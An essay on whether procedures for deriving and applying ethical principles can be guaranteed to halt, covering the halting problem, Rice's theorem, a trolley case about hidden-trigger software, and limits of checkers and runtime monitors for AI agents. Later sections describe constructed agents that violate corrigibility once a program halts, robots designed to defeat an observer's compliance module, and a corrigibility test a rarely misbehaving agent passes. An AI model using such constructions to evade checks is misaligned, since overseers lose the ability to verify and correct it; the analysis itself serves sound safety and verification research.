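# Whether Procedures That Derive Ethical Principles Can Be Guaranteed to Halt

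## What does it mean for a moral procedure to halt?

A procedure for deriving ethical principles starts from axioms, verdicts on particular cases, facts about consequences or similar material, and works towards a general moral rule. Philosophers have proposed proving principles from a few basic ones, generalising from cases on which people already agree, and adjusting principles and judgements until they fit each other. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral constraints into computers, have tried to turn some of these methods into programs. All of these methods raise the question of whether they ever finish, because a method that never returns a principle gives its user nothing to act on, even if each step is sound.

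Mathematicians asked the same question about calculation in the 1930s. Their best-known result, the undecidability of the halting problem, now appears in arguments that machines cannot be moral. To judge those arguments, a reader needs a few exact terms and an understanding of what a given procedure is supposed to do.

### Deriving, checking and applying a principle

A person can derive, check or apply a moral principle, such as "never break a promise merely because keeping it has become inconvenient". To derive it, they have to find it among all the rules that people could write down. To check it, they test a principle they already have, perhaps against a list of verdicts or the other principles they accept. To apply it, they work out whether an act, such as Ana's plan to sleep in on the morning she promised to help a friend move, violates it. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be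 Moral*, states the task of applying a principle in general terms: "given an action x determine whether or not x has moral property P".

One of these jobs can be sure to end while another is not, as an example from logic shows. Suppose someone fixes a few moral axioms and rules of inference, and gives a clerk a page meant to prove the promise principle from them. The clerk checks whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The page has finitely many lines, so the clerk finishes. To find a proof mechanically, the clerk can use the method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), which is to write out every string of characters of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, checking each in turn. This search eventually finds a proof of every provable sentence, but if the promise principle has no proof, the clerk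 may go on writing forever.

Applying a principle can also be the hard part. The principle "Do nothing that will ever contribute to a death" is short, but applying it literally means following the effects of an act through a future with no fixed end.

### Procedures that end, and procedures that may not

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so exact that a person or a machine can follow them without using judgement. McCarthy and Shapiro (1987), in *Turing Projectability*, call a function effectively computable if some algorithm, for each input, "terminates after finitely many steps" and yields the function's value. A procedure halts on an input when it stops after finitely many steps with an output. There is no upper limit on the number of steps, so a procedure that takes a trillion years to finish still halts.

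The standard model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of internal states and an endless tape, and at each step it reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves by at most one cell. Several other definitions of computation from the same decade are equivalent to it, and mathematicians accept that the model covers everything computable in principle (the Church–Turing thesis). The results below therefore apply to any moral method that someone has written out as exact instructions, but not yet to "weigh the reasons with care", because nobody has specified the steps.

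A total procedure halts on every input it can receive. Going through a checklist of ten rules is total if each rule comes with a test that ends. The instruction "do what the person you trust most would advise, and if that person has no view, ask whom *they* trust most" is exact and works for most inputs, but it is not total. It halts if the chain of trust reaches somebody with a view, but it runs forever if the chain reaches two people without views who trust each other most.

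A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure halts with the correct answer for every input. "Does this act break one of the ten rules?" is decidable under the same proviso about tests. Decidability applies to a whole family of cases, so a single question such as "Is lying ever permissible?" is trivially decidable if it has an answer. One program prints "yes" and another prints "no", both halt, and one of them is right, though people may never learn which. So nobody can use computability theory to show that a single moral question is undecidable. A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases and one procedure has to answer them all.

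For some questions, a procedure can be guaranteed to halt only when the answer is "yes". Suppose that a legislator wants to know whether a moral code ever requires two incompatible acts. She lists every situation that a finite text can describe, shortest first, and tests each for a conflict. She will eventually find a conflict if the code contains one, but otherwise her search never ends, and even a million tests without a conflict do not rule one out in the next situation. A question is semi-decidable when some procedure confirms every "yes" in this way but may run forever when the answer is "no". (The University of Toronto's *Computability and Noncomputability* notes that other books call this property "recognizable" or "recursively enumerable".) If a second procedure can confirm every "no", the question is decidable, because the legislator can alternate between the two procedures until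 one gives an answer.

Two 1965 papers introduced a weaker kind of success. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if, after some finite point, every guess is the same correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, reached the same idea by letting a machine "change its mind" finitely often. Formally, a computable function f(x, y) gives the guess about case x at stage y, and for each x there is a stage after which f(x, y) stays constant. A procedure that converges in the limit therefore stops changing its answer after finitely many stages, but it doesn't indicate when it has reached its final answer.

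The legislator can achieve this kind of success. She starts with the answer "no conflict", keeps searching, and switches to "conflict" if she finds one. She changes her answer at most once, and it is eventually right and stays right. But if the code has no conflict, she never learns that her first answer is final. Gold and Putnam both require the settled answer to be correct. A moral reasoner can also settle permanently on a mistake, and may be unable to tell that this has happened.

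### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. Running the program is only a partial solution, because if it hasn't halted yet, we may not know whether it ever will. Some programs loop for simple reasons that any competent programmer can spot, but other cases are much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem (that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether that machine halts. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

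No algorithm solves the halting problem in general. Suppose there were a checker that always halts and correctly reports, for any program p and any input, whether p halts on that input. We could then use it to build a new program q. Given the text of a program p, q first runs the checker to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If the checker reports that p halts, q loops forever. If it reports that p does not halt, q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore loops if the checker reports that it halts, and stops if the checker reports that it does not, so the report is false either way. The rest of q is easy to write, so the checker cannot exist.

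Writers usually credit this proof to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the proof nor the word "halt" in his 1936 paper, whose machines were meant to print digits forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. The result about halting follows easily from this. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to say that Turing "essentially" proved the theorem.

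The theorem rules out a single checker that can correctly tell whether any program halts, but it doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular program does.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Somebody who asks for a guarantee that a moral procedure will halt may want an answer to any of these:

1. Does this particular procedure halt?
2. Can a checker tell, for every procedure, whether it halts?
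3. Does the procedure halt in time to act?
4. Is its answer right?

Turing proved only that no universal checker can determine, for every procedure, whether it halts. Passamonti, for one, concludes from this that a moral machine might fail to reach a decision, which is a claim about a particular procedure.

For particular procedures the answer is often easy to get. Here is the ten-rule checklist as a program of two lines:

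```
for each of the ten rules: if the act breaks it, answer "forbidden" and stop
answer "permitted"
```

The number of rules still to examine starts at ten and falls by one with each test. It cannot fall below zero, so the program stops after at most ten tests. The same proof works for ten million rules. It fails only if the test for some rule might never end, as with the rule about ever contributing to a death. In that case, the designer knows which test to fix.

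Analysis can also work on far messier programs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, could tell which of 2,328 programs from a 2025 software-verification competition halt on all inputs. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 on the programs that halt and 0.97 on those that can run forever, on a scale (the F1 score) where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best conventional tool did even better under the competition's own scoring. These results are strong, but every program in the set had a known verdict, so none was like the Fermat search before Wiles. And when GPT-5 correctly judged that a program can run forever, an independent validator accepted its supporting proof only about 41% of the time. Without a valid proof, even a correct verdict is a good prediction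 rather than a guarantee.

Designers can also work from the other end and build procedures whose halting they can prove from the start. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend this for AI systems on the ground that no checker can handle arbitrary ones. (Rice's theorem extends the limit on checkers from halting to other properties of a program's behaviour.)

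### Finite memory

The theorem concerns machines with unlimited storage, whereas real computers are finite. A machine's state consists of everything it holds in memory together with its place in the program. If the machine involves no randomness and receives no new input, each state determines the next. If such a machine has N possible states and runs for N steps without halting, it has been in N + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least two of these must be the same. From the repeated state, it will go through the same sequence of states again and never halt. The machine therefore halts within N steps or never, and a checker can find out which by running it for N steps.

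A very small moral machine might store only one verdict on whether to share a painful truth, either "tell" or "keep silent". A rule of kindness changes "tell" to "keep silent", and a rule of honesty changes it back. After two steps the machine is back in its starting state, so an observer can conclude that it will repeat the cycle and never halt.

The method becomes impractical as memory grows. A memory of a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with roughly three hundred thousand digits. A computer that had taken a billion steps a second since the beginning of the universe would by now have counted to a number with 27 digits. So although the halting question is decidable for finite machines, this method of deciding it is useless on almost any machine people own. In practice, it helps to prove halting from the program's structure, as with the checklist, because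 such a proof doesn't require going through the states.

### In time, and right

Mundici and Sieg (1998), in *Computability theory*, note that the basic notions of computability impose no limits of time or space, and that feasibility is a separate concept. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difference with a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good alone can taste dreadful together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With n ingredients, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 salads, and a person who could imagine one per second would need about 34 years. The procedure always halts, but it takes too long to help anyone choose a meal. A charity choosing among thirty projects that help or hinder one another would have just as many combinations to consider.

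Faster hardware helps little, because each added ingredient doubles the work. At a billion salads per second, a bar of fifty ingredients still takes 13 days. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The number of steps in the exhaustive search grows much faster than that. Whether a procedure meets a deadline depends on the size of the input as well as on tractability. The exhaustive search finishes in seconds with four ingredients, which make only fifteen salads, but a polynomial procedure on a huge input can finish too late to help an ambulance crew.

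A procedure can be fast and guaranteed to halt but still give wrong answers. Stenseke's diner could quickly choose every ingredient that tastes good by itself. This requires checking each ingredient only once, but it combines sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which taste bad together. Similarly, a moral procedure could answer "forbidden" for every act. It is total, is easily proved to halt, and is fast enough for any emergency, but it forbids pulling a drowning child out of a pond. Conversely, the legislator who searches her code for conflicts and reports only those she finds never gives a wrong answer, though her search may never end.

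We can prove that a procedure halts without any standard of correctness, but anyone who claims that it gets ethics right must first name one. The definition of "decidable" assumes that each case has a correct answer to compare the output with. Nobody disputes the standard for arithmetic. For a moral principle, the standard might be truth, agreement with considered judgements, or what informed people would accept, and a procedure that is right by one of these can be wrong by another.

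## Does the halting problem stop a machine from reaching moral decisions?

Two papers make the best-known case that it does. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) describe a robot that has to judge somebody else's program, and prove that no robot can judge every such program correctly. Their proof is sound, but it covers less than press reports suggested. Passamonti argues that a robot may never finish judging its own next act, but this argument fails at the step where it applies Turing's theorem to a particular robot.

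### From the trolley to the repentant engineer

Englert and his co-authors at the Technical University of Darmstadt responded to proposals to make autonomous weapons moral by programming rules such as the Geneva Conventions into them. They devised four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can redirect a runaway trolley.

In the opening version, the trolley is heading for a group of children, and you can switch it onto a track where it will severely injure some workmen instead. Neither choice is simply right, so nobody can blame an agent for failing to find the right one.

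The other versions each have a right choice. In one, the switch already points to an empty track, but an infamous villainess stands beside it, ready to send the trolley towards the workmen. You are too far away to stop her except by shooting. She is renouncing evil at that moment, so you ought not to shoot, but you cannot know this because her decision is not yet fixed. In the next, she is already pulling the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. You ought not to shoot here either, and the facts that make this right are fixed, but you do not know about the rust. A human and a robot are equally unable to identify the right choice in these cases.

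The last version removes these obstacles. The railway repairs the switch and orders an automatic control for it. The engineer who built the control is the villainess, who says she has repented. She delivers it in person and hands over its source code. The software may be harmless, or it may contain a hidden instruction, triggered by a certain date or sequence of signals, that sends a train onto a closed track where people are working. A guard detains her while checking the code. The guard must eventually release her and let her install the software if it is harmless, but must keep her in custody if it is malicious.

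Here one of the two choices is right, the guard has all the relevant information, and nothing depends on chance or free will. The program's text determines what the software will do on every input, and therefore whether the engineer should go free. But if the guard is a robot, no single algorithm can let it work out the right choice from the text for every program she might hand over.

A question about a single program is always trivially decidable, so the proof concerns a robot that must handle any program she might have written.

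### Why it does not help that the software is fast

The engineer may add a promise that her software runs in linear time, which means that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the input. This seems very helpful, because the halting problem arises from programs that run forever, and hers always halts. The robot can try the software on any input and see what happens within a known number of steps.

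Proposition 10 of the paper shows that the robot's task is still impossible for programs that stop within c·n + c steps on every input of n bits, for some known whole number c. Given such a program, the robot must decide whether any input makes it reach one marked instruction, which in the story sends a train onto the closed track.

The proof turns every halting question into a question about railway software. Take any program B and any input y, and suppose we want to know whether B halts on y. We write the following control program, which ignores everything about its input except the length:

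```
let n be the length of the input
run B on y for at most n steps
if B has halted, send the train onto the closed track and stop
otherwise, set the switch correctly and stop
```

The control program always stops quickly, because on an input of n bits it simulates at most n steps of B. Suppose B halts on y after exactly a million steps. The control program behaves perfectly on every input shorter than a million bits and diverts the train on every input of a million bits or more. If B never halts on y, the control program is harmless on all inputs. A robot that could always tell harmless from malicious software could therefore tell whether B halts on y, for every B and y, and no algorithm can do that.

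Each test of the software is easy, but there are infinitely many possible inputs. The robot is in the same position as the legislator searching her code for conflicts. Malice is semi-decidable, since the robot will eventually find an input that triggers the hidden instruction if there is one. Innocence is not semi-decidable, and if the software is harmless, the tests never end and an innocent engineer stays in custody for good.

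The robot could release her after some fixed number of tests, but it would also release an engineer whose trigger is one bit longer than the longest input it tried. It could instead release her at once and arrest her again if it later finds a trigger. Its verdict would eventually settle on the right one, but a train might reach the workmen first. Englert and colleagues give the robot unlimited time, and point out that a limit on how long it may detain an innocent person would only make its task harder.

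Programmers also cannot solve the problem by giving the robot more methods for recognising programs that never halt. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes "ever more convoluted ways in which a program can loop", and no fixed algorithm recognises them all. Every robot must fail on infinitely many programs. If a robot failed on only finitely many, programmers could add a table of the right answers for those programs and produce a robot that never failed, which is impossible.

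### How far the engineer's case reaches

The robot in the example has one short moral rule and no competing considerations to weigh. It gets stuck on a factual question about a piece of software. Big Think's *Robot Algorithms Can’t Answer Ethical Dilemmas, Say Programmers and Ethicists* therefore misexplained the result when it said that "moral calculations are complicated endlessly by introducing countervailing possibilities". Motherboard was more accurate in noting that the halting problem does not prevent people from proving that a program does the right thing.

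Readers of KentuckyFC's *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*, a summary of the paper on the discussion site Slashdot, raised other objections. One commenter argued that the robot needs correct answers only for reasonably written programs, and can treat needlessly tangled code as a sign of guilt. This policy seems sensible for a railway, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because an honest engineer with a messy style would stay locked up, which counts as the wrong outcome in the example.

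Englert and colleagues recommend a more careful policy of the same kind, in which regulators require the makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof always ends, as it did for the clerk with the promise principle, so a robot that releases the engineer if and only if her proof is correct always reaches a decision.

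This robot still detains some innocent people, however good its proof system is. Suppose every harmless program could be proved harmless in some reliable proof system. The robot could then alternate between searching for a proof and searching for a trigger, and one of the searches would always succeed. That would make the question decidable, which contradicts Proposition 10, so some harmless programs must lack a proof. An engineer who knows the rule in advance can often avoid this problem by writing software that is easy to prove harmless, which is a good reason to ask her for the proof instead of leaving the robot to find one.

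There has been little academic discussion of the example. van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, call it a "somewhat special problem", since the robot's choice depends on solving the halting problem for another agent's program. Englert and colleagues concede that such cases may be rare and contrived, but add that it is surprisingly hard to say how rare, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion that a given algorithm handles correctly depends on how one encodes programs as strings of symbols. The proof therefore shows that every robot will fail in some case, but not how often.

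The paper's military version is set in a future where software drives all cars and lorries in convoys, and terrorists tamper with it to cause mass crashes. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their autopilots, with orders to use lethal force if, and only if, the code is malicious. The paper argues that such cases support a ban on autonomous weapons. Several Slashdot commenters replied that a killer robot need not be perfect, only better than a frightened soldier. Either might perform better, and computability theory is irrelevant to which one does. The case for a ban needs evidence about how machines and soldiers perform, or an argument that machines should not make such decisions at all.

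Englert and colleagues also worry about the opposite misuse of their theorem. A government whose machines had committed a war crime might dismiss it as a provably unavoidable exception. This would be a bad excuse, because the proof shows that every machine must fail on some input, but not that this machine had to fail on this one. A better program might well have handled that case.

Railway equipment has finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. A checker can in principle map which states of the control lead to which and look for a path to the hidden instruction, but, as with the halting question, most machines have far too many states for this.

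Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study the similar question of whether an AI agent that writes and runs programs will ever run a dangerous one. They find that no algorithm can answer this in general. Limiting the agent's context, the values it handles and its running time makes the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a polynomial-time procedure for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

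### Passamonti's drone

Passamonti argues that machines that learn their moral principles from examples cannot be moral agents, because the halting problem obstructs their moral reasoning. He starts from the general question of whether an act has a moral property, and narrows it to what he calls a constrained algorithmic moral question, in which the machine judges the act by moral commitments it already has. His example is a military drone with three commitments, one of them to the laws of war. He then imagines a Moral Checking Machine, which would determine whether the drone's reasoning will ever reach an answer. Turing proved that no checker can do this for every program. Passamonti concludes that the drone might fail to decide what to do, whereas a human operator would always decide.

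The conclusion does not follow. According to the theorem, every proposed checker fails on some program, but Passamonti needs the claim that there is a situation in which the drone's own program never halts. If the inference were valid, it would apply to any program, including the ten-rule checklist and a program that adds two and two, both of which plainly halt.

Whether the drone can get stuck depends on how it tests its commitments. Suppose it may strike only a vehicle that its image classifier labels as military, and may not strike within a kilometre of any hospital on a list or when it counts more than a set number of civilians nearby. A typical image classifier performs a fixed number of multiplications on a picture of a given size. The hospital search goes through a finite list, and the civilian count covers a fixed number of camera frames. If the three tests take at most a, b and c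 steps, the drone reaches a verdict on a proposed strike in at most a + b + c steps, plus a few more to combine the results. If it has forty possible acts to compare, it needs at most forty times as long. If its commitments forbid all forty, that is still an answer, and its designers can decide beforehand what the drone should do in that case.

It makes no difference here that the machine learned its principles from examples. A trained classifier with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation on every picture of the same size, whatever it has learned. Some of the machines Passamonti has in mind are therefore among the easiest to prove halt on every input.

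A designer could build a drone that gets stuck. It might predict the consequences of a strike with no limit on how far ahead it looks, or keep revising its priorities until they no longer conflict. Passamonti is interested in machines capable of "recursive moral reasoning", and a machine that feeds its conclusions back into its own reasoning may loop forever. The designer then has to show that some quantity, such as the number of options still under consideration, eventually runs out. If she can't, she has found a problem with her design that doesn't depend on Turing's proof.

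Read most charitably, Passamonti's point is that the designers of a complicated moral machine may be unable to tell whether it always halts, and can't count on any automatic tool to tell them. This is true, but a missing proof is not evidence that the machine will fail, and imperfect tools can still help. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, describe tools that never give a wrong verdict about whether a program halts, but may answer "unknown". These tools can prove that moderately large industrial programs halt, including some Windows hardware drivers. A designer who gets "unknown" for her drone can simplify its program until she gets a proof.

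Passamonti also describes moral reasoning as "computationally intractable" for these machines because of the halting problem. This confuses procedures that take too long with procedures that may never halt. Like the diner at the salad bar, a drone that compares every combination of its possible targets may miss its deadline even though it is certain to halt. Its designers would need a faster method or a smaller set of options, and a Moral Checking Machine would not help them.

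Nobody seems to have published a reply to Passamonti, but van Leeuwen and Wiedermann had already described robots in a way that answers him. They write that robot programs "always produce an output action in finite time". They model a robot's control program as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting that repeats for as long as the robot is on. The program as a whole is not meant to halt, just as a lift's program is not, but each round of planning must end with an action. They assume this rather than prove it for all robots, but engineers can build robots that satisfy the assumption.

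The drone's commitment to the laws of war does raise a serious difficulty, but it concerns applying those laws correctly rather than halting. Schieman (2022) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following such laws is far more demanding than it looks, because the rules are of different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the situation as a whole. A drone's procedure might halt within a second and wrongly classify a farmer carrying a rifle as a combatant.

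### Would a human always decide?

Passamonti's contrast with the human operator is fair only if both must meet the same standard. If the standard is to reach some verdict, right or wrong, human operators usually meet it, though they sometimes freeze or pass the decision to a superior. They often stop deliberating because they are tired or out of time. A machine can easily meet this standard too, since a timer can stop its deliberation. Passamonti draws on the dual-process model in moral psychology, which holds that people judge partly by quick intuition and partly by slower reasoning. A rule of thumb can end a machine's deliberation just as an intuition can end a person's.

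If the standard is to reach the right verdict every time, the machine may well fail, but there is no reason to think that the operator would succeed. In the example of the engineer's guard, a robot can always reach a decision by releasing everybody or by releasing nobody, but no robot can always reach the correct decision.

In one version of their last example, Englert and colleagues have a human guard check the code by hand, but they decline to say whether the guard can always choose correctly. They also leave open whether a Turing machine could compute human thought. KentuckyFC went further and concluded that if the brain is a Turing machine, people cannot always decide the case either. If some program could reproduce all of the guard's judgements, Proposition 10 would apply to that program, and so to the guard. Anyone who claims that a human guard would always succeed is therefore claiming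 that human judgement can do what no algorithm can.

The history of mathematics offers little support for that claim. Suppose the engineer's software checks more possible counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem as its input gets longer, and diverts the train if it finds one. The software is harmless, but no human guard could have known this before Wiles proved the theorem. His proof shows that people can sometimes settle a very hard case, but not that they can settle all of them. A program that searched through all possible proofs would also eventually find one for this theorem, if its proof system were strong enough.

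### Moral choices that depend on undecidable facts

The engineer's case shows that some moral choices depend on facts that no algorithm can determine in every case. The rule "release her if the software is harmless, and hold her if it is not" is short, clear and easy to accept, but no procedure that always halts can apply it correctly to every program, because such a procedure would also decide which programs are harmless.

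The problem also arises outside morality. The Orange Duck's *The Halting Problem and The Moral Arbitrator* (2016), a blog post, describes an arbitrator who can always predict whether an act will turn out to be immoral, and a contrarian who asks for the prediction about himself and then does the opposite. The post applies the same argument to the question "will this door be opened?" A bank that wants to buy only software that will never miscalculate a balance faces the same limit.

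The limit matters for ethics because people adopt rules of this form. A hospital might resolve never to install a program that could, on any input, reveal a patient's records. If it insists on applying this rule correctly to every program, it will wait forever in some cases. It can instead install only programs with a computer-checked proof that they never reveal records. It can always follow this second rule, but it will turn away some safe programs, perhaps including one that would have saved lives. The hospital has to judge whether the extra protection is worth that loss, a moral question that the theorem does not settle.

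## Can an outside checker certify a machine's moral reasoning?

A hospital that installs only programs with a proof of good behaviour has to turn away some safe ones. It can't avoid this loss by using a general checker that determines whether any given program always obeys the hospital's rule. A theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953 implies that nobody can build such a checker, for this rule or for almost any other rule about what programs do.

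### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. A property concerns input-output behaviour if any two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. One example is "never reveals a patient's records". Whether a program is shorter than a thousand lines depends instead on its text, and a checker can find out by counting the lines.

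Rice judged programs by the results they return. A program can do harm without ever returning a result, so Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. Applied to the hospital's rule, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker always halts and correctly reports, for every program, whether it always obeys the rule.
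2. Take a program that plainly breaks the rule, such as one that prints a patient's file whatever its input. Call it Leak.
3. Take any program B and any input y, and write a new program: "Run B on y without showing anything. If that run ends, do what Leak does."
4. If B never halts on y, the new program never does anything visible, so it obeys the rule. If B does halt, the new program prints the file and breaks the rule.
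5. The checker's report on the new program therefore tells us whether B halts on y. This works for every B and y, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Some rules require action, such as "answer every patient who calls". A program that does nothing breaks this rule, so in step 2 we replace Leak with a program that obeys it. The new program then obeys the rule exactly when B halts, and the contradiction follows as before. Englert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about one railway rule, even for software that always finishes quickly. Rice's theorem, by contrast, covers every rule about behaviour that some programs obey and others break.

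Rice's theorem does not cover rules with a built-in time limit, such as "reveals no records in its first million steps." A program can break this rule while a slower program that does the same things follows it. For a given input, a checker can test whether a program follows the rule by running it for a million steps.

Duties are harder to certify than prohibitions. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks which verdicts finite evidence can support. As with the engineer's railway software, breaches of a prohibition are semi-decidable but compliance is not. For a duty to answer every caller, neither breach nor compliance is semi-decidable. No finite log can show that all future callers will get an answer, or that a caller who is still waiting never will, since the answer may come in the next minute.

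Two programs, each built from a program B and an input y, show that no checker can confirm every case of compliance or every case of neglect. On its nth call, the first runs B on y for n steps, answers if B has not halted, and otherwise hangs. It therefore answers every call exactly when B never halts on y. The second runs B on y to the end before it answers anyone, so it neglects its callers exactly when B never halts on y. A checker that could confirm every case of either kind could also confirm every case in which a program never halts, which would make the halting problem decidable. A deadline would let a checker confirm neglect by observing a missed deadline, but it would not help confirm compliance.

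### Robots that always act

Rice's theorem as it stands does not apply to van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's robots. Every round of planning must end with an action, so a robot cannot wait for B to finish, as the program in step 3 may do.

In one model, a robot's next action depends on its program, its internal state and the situation it senses. Robots can read one another's programs and states, and one robot can "target" another by sending it a message meant to influence what it does. A list of exceptional situations contains those in which a robot can act either well or badly in an observer's judgment. It might include scenes in an operating room or versions of the trolley problem. A message to a robot in such a situation depends on the recipient's program, state and situation, but not on the sender's state. The observer has access to all the programs and data, and wants to know whether the robots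 obey some rule of law or ethics.

No algorithm can tell the observer, for every robot, whether it will always obey. Suppose one nursing robot always obeys and a variant of it sometimes doesn't. A third robot behaves like the first, but also runs B on y for another hundred steps in every round, and switches to the variant's behavior if B halts. Each round still ends because a hundred steps is finite. The third robot always obeys exactly when B never halts, so an algorithm that answered the observer's question for all robots would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

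This proof assumes robots with unlimited memory, because B's working data may grow without end. It also assumes a programming language that lets people combine programs, and a rule that is "non-trivial", meaning that some robot always obeys it and a modified version of that robot does not.

For robots with limited memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann turn to a narrower question, which is whether one robot's message to another obeys the rule. They suppose that the observer has a module that always answers this correctly with "yes" or "no", and that the module is small and fast enough to run on a robot. They then write a robot program that defeats it:

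```
when targeting robot R in a certain exceptional situation:
  if R's program is no longer than this one, ask the module:
    would a robot with R's program, targeting R here, obey the rule?
  if the answer is yes, send a message that breaks the rule
  if the answer is no, send a message that obeys it
```

When two robots with this program meet, the question put to the module concerns the message the sender is about to choose. If the module answers "yes", the message breaks the rule, and if it answers "no", the message obeys the rule, so the module is wrong either way.

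This argument doesn't rely on the halting problem, but it rules out only a module that the robots themselves can use. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann go too far when they conclude that no deterministic module, "algorithmic or otherwise", can do the job. Their proof requires that the sender be able to consult the module, and an observer can keep the module to herself or run it on a computer far larger than any robot's. Since every planning round ends, she could run a copy of the sender's planning and judge the message before it goes out. This fails only if the planning calls her own module, because the copy would then call the module, which would start another copy, and so on. Pérez-Acle proves a more exact limit, which is that a checker that is always right about programs with a given amount of memory needs at least roughly that much memory itself.

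Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also advise lawmakers to write ethical laws that leave no room for differing opinions, with the rules of chess as a model. But the rules of chess are non-trivial as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann define the term, because they allow some moves and forbid others. Clear rules make a message easier to judge but don't prevent anyone from building the contrary robot. The two researchers also suggest limiting which programs people may use, which does address the problem.

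### What the law can do without a universal checker

Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, applies the halting problem to laws that would require AI systems to follow ethical norms. He asks whether a developer or regulator can determine in advance that a system will consistently follow those norms once it is running. He argues that no algorithm can do this for all systems and all inputs, although it is possible for some.

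Brennan then finds that legal rules have so far not made up for the missing algorithm. It is unclear which rules should govern liability for the use or misuse of AI, and how they would work in concrete cases. Current proposals may also fail to meet the ethical norm of explicability that they would presumably impose on AI.

These are serious problems, but no theorem rules out solving them. A court deciding whether to award damages must determine what a system did to a particular patient, and it can often do so from a finite record. A regulator can refuse a licence to any system whose maker offers too little evidence, without having to sort every possible program into safe and unsafe.

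The law can also require control at the moment of action. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that must stay within a refund limit. No algorithm can read an arbitrary program and determine whether it will stay within such a limit. But a shop can enforce the limit by sending every refund through a payment system that keeps a running total and declines any refund that would push the total over the limit.

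Amer and colleagues prove the general version for a monitor that sees each action before it happens and can stop it. Such a monitor can block every action that a rule forbids, and no others, if an algorithm can tell from the actions so far whether the next one would break the rule.

A runtime monitor need not predict a program's next action, because it can wait for the program to request the action and then examine the request. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works for the company Mashin, overlooks this when he infers from Rice's theorem that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. His own proposal uses this kind of monitor. His programs can only request effects, and a single gateway grants or refuses each request. Rice's theorem is an obstacle to judging programs in advance from their text, but it doesn't limit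 monitors that examine each request as it is made.

Monitors also have limits. The hospital's gateway can easily block access to a file, but a rule forbidding any message that would lead its reader to do harm is much harder to enforce, because the gateway must work out what each message would cause before letting it through. A monitor that can only stop a program also cannot make it fulfil a duty, such as getting a patient's call answered.

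### Certifying a limited stretch of behaviour

Another way to avoid the impossibility results is to ask only about a limited period. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, a machine's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi's design gives an agent five separate goals: deferring to humans, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It weights them so that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for human approval.

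But an attacker might overwrite the five goals, and a checker would then have to judge an arbitrary program. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The agent in his proof, much like the hospital program in step 3, idles unless a given program halts, and then violates corrigibility.

He then limits the question to a fixed number of interactions, which can grow at most polynomially with the length of the agent's description. For this case, he claims that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero.

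His proof does not establish this. The test simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to protect private data, and outputs "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run in a thousand would almost always pass, although its chance of a violation is not zero.

A better test that is just as fast is unlikely to exist. An agent could pick random truth values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehave if they make the formula true. Its chance of misbehaving would be zero exactly when no values make the formula true, and most computer scientists doubt that any polynomial-time algorithm, randomised or not, can determine this for all formulas.

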